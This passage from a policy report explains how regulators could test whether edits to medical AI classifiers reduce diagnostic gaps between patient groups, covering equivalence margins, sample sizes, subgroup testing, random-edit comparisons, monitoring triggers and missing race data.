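| Gap in sensitivity | 12.5 points | 2 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | −3 to 28 points | 0.6 to 3.4 points |
| Statistically significant? | No | Yes |
| Shown to be under 5 points? | No | Yes |

The difference in the small study is not significant, but the data are compatible with a gap of 28 points. In the large study, the difference is significant but may be too small to matter much. If regulators accepted a non-significant result as proof of equality, a maker could improve its chance of passing by testing fewer patients.

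Medical researchers have long made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the maker:

1. Before the study, choose a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable.
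2. Measure the gap and calculate its confidence interval.
3. Pass the device only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions.

The margin can't be zero, because only an infinitely large study could show exact equality, as *Through the looking glass* explains. Equivalence trials typically use 90% intervals, but FDA's draft guidance generally expects 95% intervals for a study's main results. The calculations below follow the stricter standard.

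One precedent in health care is *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), which covers software that helps decide whether an insurer will approve a treatment in advance. Anterior checks whether error rates differ between groups by more than a set tolerance. It rejects the simpler goal of equal approval rates because groups may differ in their need for treatment.

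Choosing the margin is a clinical and ethical decision. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* recommends specifying and justifying it in advance as the largest clinically acceptable difference. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest that auditors could base the tolerated gap on the standard of care before the model was introduced. That is a useful upper limit, but if doctors already miss more disease in one group, using it as the margin would allow the device to be as biased as they are.

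The margin is easier to judge as a number of patients. If 500 of every 10,000 patients in a group are ill, a 5-point gap in sensitivity means 25 more missed diagnoses in that group. This might be tolerable for a condition that another test will soon reveal, but not for a collapsed lung. The maker should also limit how far sensitivity or specificity may fall in any group, since a device could meet the margin by performing equally badly in every group.

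### How many patients the test needs

The width of the interval depends on the number of ill patients, because only they count towards sensitivity. For two groups with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and n ill patients in each, the 95% interval extends either side of the measured gap by about

1.96 × √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)) / n]

If sensitivity is 0.85 in both groups, s(1 − s) is 0.1275. For an interval of plus or minus 0.05, n must be 2 × 0.1275 × (1.96 / 0.05)², or about 392 ill patients per group. If only 5% of patients have the disease, the maker would need to test 392 / 0.05, or about 7,800 patients per group. The formulas from Singh and colleagues also divide the variance of sensitivity by the disease's prevalence.

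That sample is large enough to measure the gap to within 5 points, but a device tested on it would almost never pass a 5-point equivalence test. An interval 10 points wide fits between −5 and +5 only if the measured gap is exactly zero. The next table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is zero.

| Goal, with sensitivity 85% in both groups | Ill patients per group | All patients per group at 5% prevalence |
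|---|---|---|
| Interval of plus or minus 5 points | 392 | 7,840 |
| 80% chance of passing a 10-point margin | 268 | 5,360 |
| 80% chance of passing a 5-point margin | 1,072 | 21,440 |

If the true gap were 2 points, a study would need more than 2,000 ill patients per group to have the same probability of passing a 5-point margin. A regulator that wants a tight margin therefore needs a large study.

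The last column applies when a maker tests patients as they arrive. The maker could test far fewer patients by collecting confirmed cases from hospital archives, plus a separate sample of healthy patients to measure specificity. But archived cases may be easier to detect, and they leave out patients whose doctors never found the disease. An independent panel should check the diagnoses, including those of some patients recorded as healthy.

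FDA's draft recommends allowing for repeated observations of the same patient, so 392 scans from 100 patients would not be enough. Unequal group sizes can also be more efficient. If sensitivity were 90% in one group and 70% in the other, the best split by Singh and colleagues' formula would take about 60% of the ill patients from the second group, because results vary more there.

### Small groups and combinations

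No maker could run a full equivalence test on every combination of attributes. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. Each combination would need 392 ill patients, for a total of 15,680. At 5% prevalence, the study would have to enroll more than 310,000 patients to find that many.

Test results from a small group of patients can reveal little about how well a model works for that group. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the confidence interval for one heart ultrasound model's balanced accuracy was 21 points wide for white patients. For other racial groups, it was between 67 and 100 points wide, and a 100-point interval includes every possible result.

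Regulators should ask for different evidence depending on the size of the group. The maker should have to pass an equivalence test for the group the edit is meant to help and for other large groups. For smaller groups and combinations of groups, it should report counts and confidence intervals and look for signs of serious harm. If the device found 10 of 12 ill patients in a small group, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 55% to 95%. The maker could not claim to have closed the gap for that group, but reporting the result would still be better than leaving it out.

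*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) similarly distinguishes certifying performance across many groups from flagging groups with a likely problem. One of its tests flags intersectional groups whose error exceeds a target by more than 0.05. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a toolbox for this kind of search in medical imaging, and it includes ways to pick out the most important combinations.

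Searching many groups produces false alarms. With 40 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about two would appear significant by chance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all other patients and uses a Bonferroni correction, which would lower the 5% level to 0.125% for 40 comparisons. This prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps easier to miss, so a maker should also publish the uncorrected results. An equivalence test needs no correction if the device must pass in every group, because each extra test only adds another chance to fail.

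Ordinary formulas can be unreliable in very small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations that they became more accurate once subgroups had about 200 patients. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a Bayesian method when there are too few patients for the ordinary test, which by default requires at least 30. Such methods describe the uncertainty better, but they cannot make up for missing evidence, and failing to detect unfairness with them does not show that a device is fair.

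### Random edits and simpler remedies

A narrower gap after an edit does not show that the edit worked for the reason the maker gives. Alam's experiments with attention heads showed how much random removal alone can change a model's answers. A maker should therefore compare its edit with random ones of the same size:

- For pruning, remove the same number of random units from the same layers.
- For erasure, shuffle the patients' recorded attributes and fit the eraser again, as Sharma did.
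- For steering, use random directions of the same length.

Nineteen random edits are a reasonable minimum to compare with the chosen edit. If the chosen edit were no better than a random one, it would rank first out of the 20 only 5% of the time. The comparison requires computing time but no extra patients, and the maker can run it on development data.

Patients benefit from a smaller gap however it was achieved, so failing this comparison should not automatically block a device that passes its clinical tests. But if random damage to the network closes the gap equally well, the maker has not found the cause of the gap, and there is less reason to expect the benefit to survive an update or a move to another hospital.

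The maker should also compare the edit with the simplest remedy that could work, such as a new threshold, a refitted head or retraining on balanced data. For a language model, the simple remedies include an instruction to ignore irrelevant characteristics. In the invented chest X-ray classifier, lowering the shared threshold to 0.3 raises group B's sensitivity to 90%, but it also flags all 800 healthy patients in group A. Erasing group membership does better because it doesn't change group A's results. Separate thresholds would work as well as erasure, but only if hospitals knew each patient's group.

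Notified bodies have a stronger basis than FDA for requesting this comparison, because the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible and the 510(k) test does not.

### Other hospitals and later updates

The maker should test the edited and unedited versions at hospitals that supplied no data for the model or the edit, without refitting anything. It should report each hospital separately, because a pooled result could hide a hospital where the edit makes the gap worse. If each of three hospitals contributed about 131 ill patients per group, the interval for each hospital's gap would extend nearly 9 points either way. This could detect a failure as large as the 11-point gap Schrouff and colleagues reported in cardiac units, but would miss smaller ones.

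Makers could collect some of this evidence through shadow testing, in which the device analyses real patients' data but clinicians do not see its output. Lenz lists this among the methods FDA is considering for generative devices, and the Chamber wants examples of when it would be reliable enough to support a review. Shadow testing suits edited devices well because the old version can keep guiding care while the new one runs alongside it. But it can't show how clinicians would respond to the new output, so a device that informs their decisions may also need a reader study.

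After each planned update, the maker should repeat the group tests with and without the edit. It should replace some of the test patients each time, because otherwise it will gradually choose updates that work well for those particular patients. For a small update, a paired test can show whether any results have changed. If the maker switches to a new foundation model, it should carry out the full plan.

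A foundation model on another company's servers may change without warning. In its discussion paper, FDA asks how makers can detect and respond to such updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One inexpensive control would be to run a fixed set of stored cases every day and compare the outputs with saved ones. If the outputs changed unexpectedly, the maker would suspend the update or repeat its tests.

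### Monitoring with a trigger for action

Monitoring protects patients only if someone has decided in advance which result will prompt action. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported that FDA asked for advice on such triggers in September 2025, in a public request about measuring how AI devices perform in use. In an earlier letter quoted by the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association wrote that bias and model drift show "the need for measurement and evaluation after deployment". It also encouraged FDA to update its adverse event reporting to capture differences between a model's training data and its real patients.

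A simple trigger, such as a 5-point limit on the gap in sensitivity between two groups, can cause too many false alarms. Suppose a maker confirms 100 ill patients in each group every quarter, and true sensitivity is 90% in both. The measured gap would still exceed 5 points, in either direction, in about one in four quarterly checks. Over a full year, with 400 patients in each group, this would happen less than 2% of the time. If the true gap were 10 points, the measured yearly gap would exceed the limit in about 98% of years. A two-stage trigger uses both the quarterly and yearly results.

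| Signal (invented limits) | Response |
|---|---|
| Gap above 5 points in one quarter | Check the labels, equipment and mix of patients |
| Gap above 5 points over four quarters | Warn hospitals, arrange a second reading for the affected group and begin a correction |
| Several serious missed diagnoses with a common cause | Act immediately, without waiting for the statistics |

Hospitals rarely follow up patients whom a device labels healthy, so to find missed disease, the maker could pay radiologists to reread a random sample of those patients' scans. At 5% prevalence, 1,000 scans labeled healthy from group B would contain about 17 missed cases with the unedited classifier and about 7 with the edited one. If the edited classifier's count rose from 7 towards 17, that would suggest the edit had stopped working.

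*Suitability Filter* offers an early warning that doesn't need new diagnoses. It estimates the probability that each prediction is correct, averages those probabilities for new data, and tests whether the average has fallen by more than a set margin. A maker could apply it separately to each patient group, but the estimates would have to be reliable in every group. If the device confidently labelled ill patients in group B healthy, the filter could wrongly rate those predictions as likely to be correct.

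### What probes can and cannot add

A probe measures whether an attribute is still readable after an edit, but regulators need to know whether patients receive worse results. A linear probe is especially weak evidence after LEACE. Even a nonlinear probe cannot show whether the disease score uses the attribute, and if it fails to find the attribute, a stronger probe might still succeed.

Probing ill and healthy patients separately is more relevant to underdiagnosis. He and colleagues show that a probe run on everyone together can mislead. In their chest X-rays, whether a lung had collapsed predicted the presence of a chest tube with an AUROC of about 0.89. After erasure, probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. But a probe run on all patients, using only the representation, scored below 0.89, which could wrongly suggest that the representation revealed nothing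 about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

Averaging this test's results across diagnoses can hide a strong signal among ill patients, so the maker should report results for each diagnosis separately. A device can also miss more disease in one group than in others even if no probe can identify that group.

Probes are still useful for quality control. A manufacturer can use them to confirm that it has installed an eraser correctly, and a sudden rise in a probe's AUROC after an update is a reason to repeat the clinical tests. Probes need fewer patients than tests of sensitivity because they can use data from healthy patients as well as from those with the disease.

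### Missing race data in Europe

European hospital records often lack race or ethnicity, so many makers could not run these tests on existing data. Article 4a of the AI Act permits makers to use this data to correct bias under strict conditions, but that does not help where hospitals never recorded it. A maker could instead run a dedicated study at a few hospitals, asking patients to describe their own ethnicity and telling them why the information matters. People who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse, so the maker should report how many declined.

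US data can help but should not be enough on its own, because racial categories, access to care and equipment differ between countries, and performance gaps do not reliably carry over from one hospital to another. Guessing ethnicity from a patient's name, country of birth or X-ray would be worse, because wrong guesses would put patients in the wrong groups and could hide a real gap.

A maker that lacks race data should still test by age and sex, which hospitals routinely record. If a maker cannot test by ethnicity, a notified body should require the maker to say so in the instructions and should reject any claim that the edit removed ethnic bias.

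### Cost and delay

The full plan would be expensive, and a small company might decide to leave a known gap alone instead of paying to correct it. Industry and doctors both want requirements that depend on risk. The Chamber warned FDA that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful devices, and the American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Covington notes that FDA's discussion paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. Patients commented on the paper as well, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

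For edited devices, regulators could vary the margin and the number of patients they require according to the harm a wrong result might cause. They should always ask for results for each group, because without them nobody would know whether the edit had helped.

Provider groups told FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). This is a good reason for makers to pay for validating an edit. But they need the diagnoses and demographic records that hospitals hold, so contracts should cover access to those data.

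The most serious objection to requiring a long study is that it delays the edit. If 5% of patients are ill, the unedited classifier misses 150 ill patients among every 10,000 in group B, and the edited one would miss 50. The delay could therefore lead to 100 avoidable missed diagnoses for every 10,000 group B patients scanned during the study, though the edit would also cause 950 more false alarms.

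Regulators can reduce the delay by asking for the evidence in two stages. Before release, the maker would have to show that the edit helps the target group and does not seriously harm any other large group. A paired test could quickly show the benefit. If the edited model detected 20 more of 100 ill patients in group B and missed none that the original had detected, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from 12 to 28 percentage points. After release, the maker would have a fixed period to show that the remaining gap was within the margin. Until then, hospitals would reread group B's apparently healthy scans.

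Under this approach, the regulator would accept some uncertainty about the size of the benefit in return for monitoring, an exchange FDA is considering for generative devices. This is easier to justify for an edit to a device already in use than for an entirely new device, because withholding the edit leaves patients exposed to a known fault. The regulator would need the legal power to enforce the second stage.
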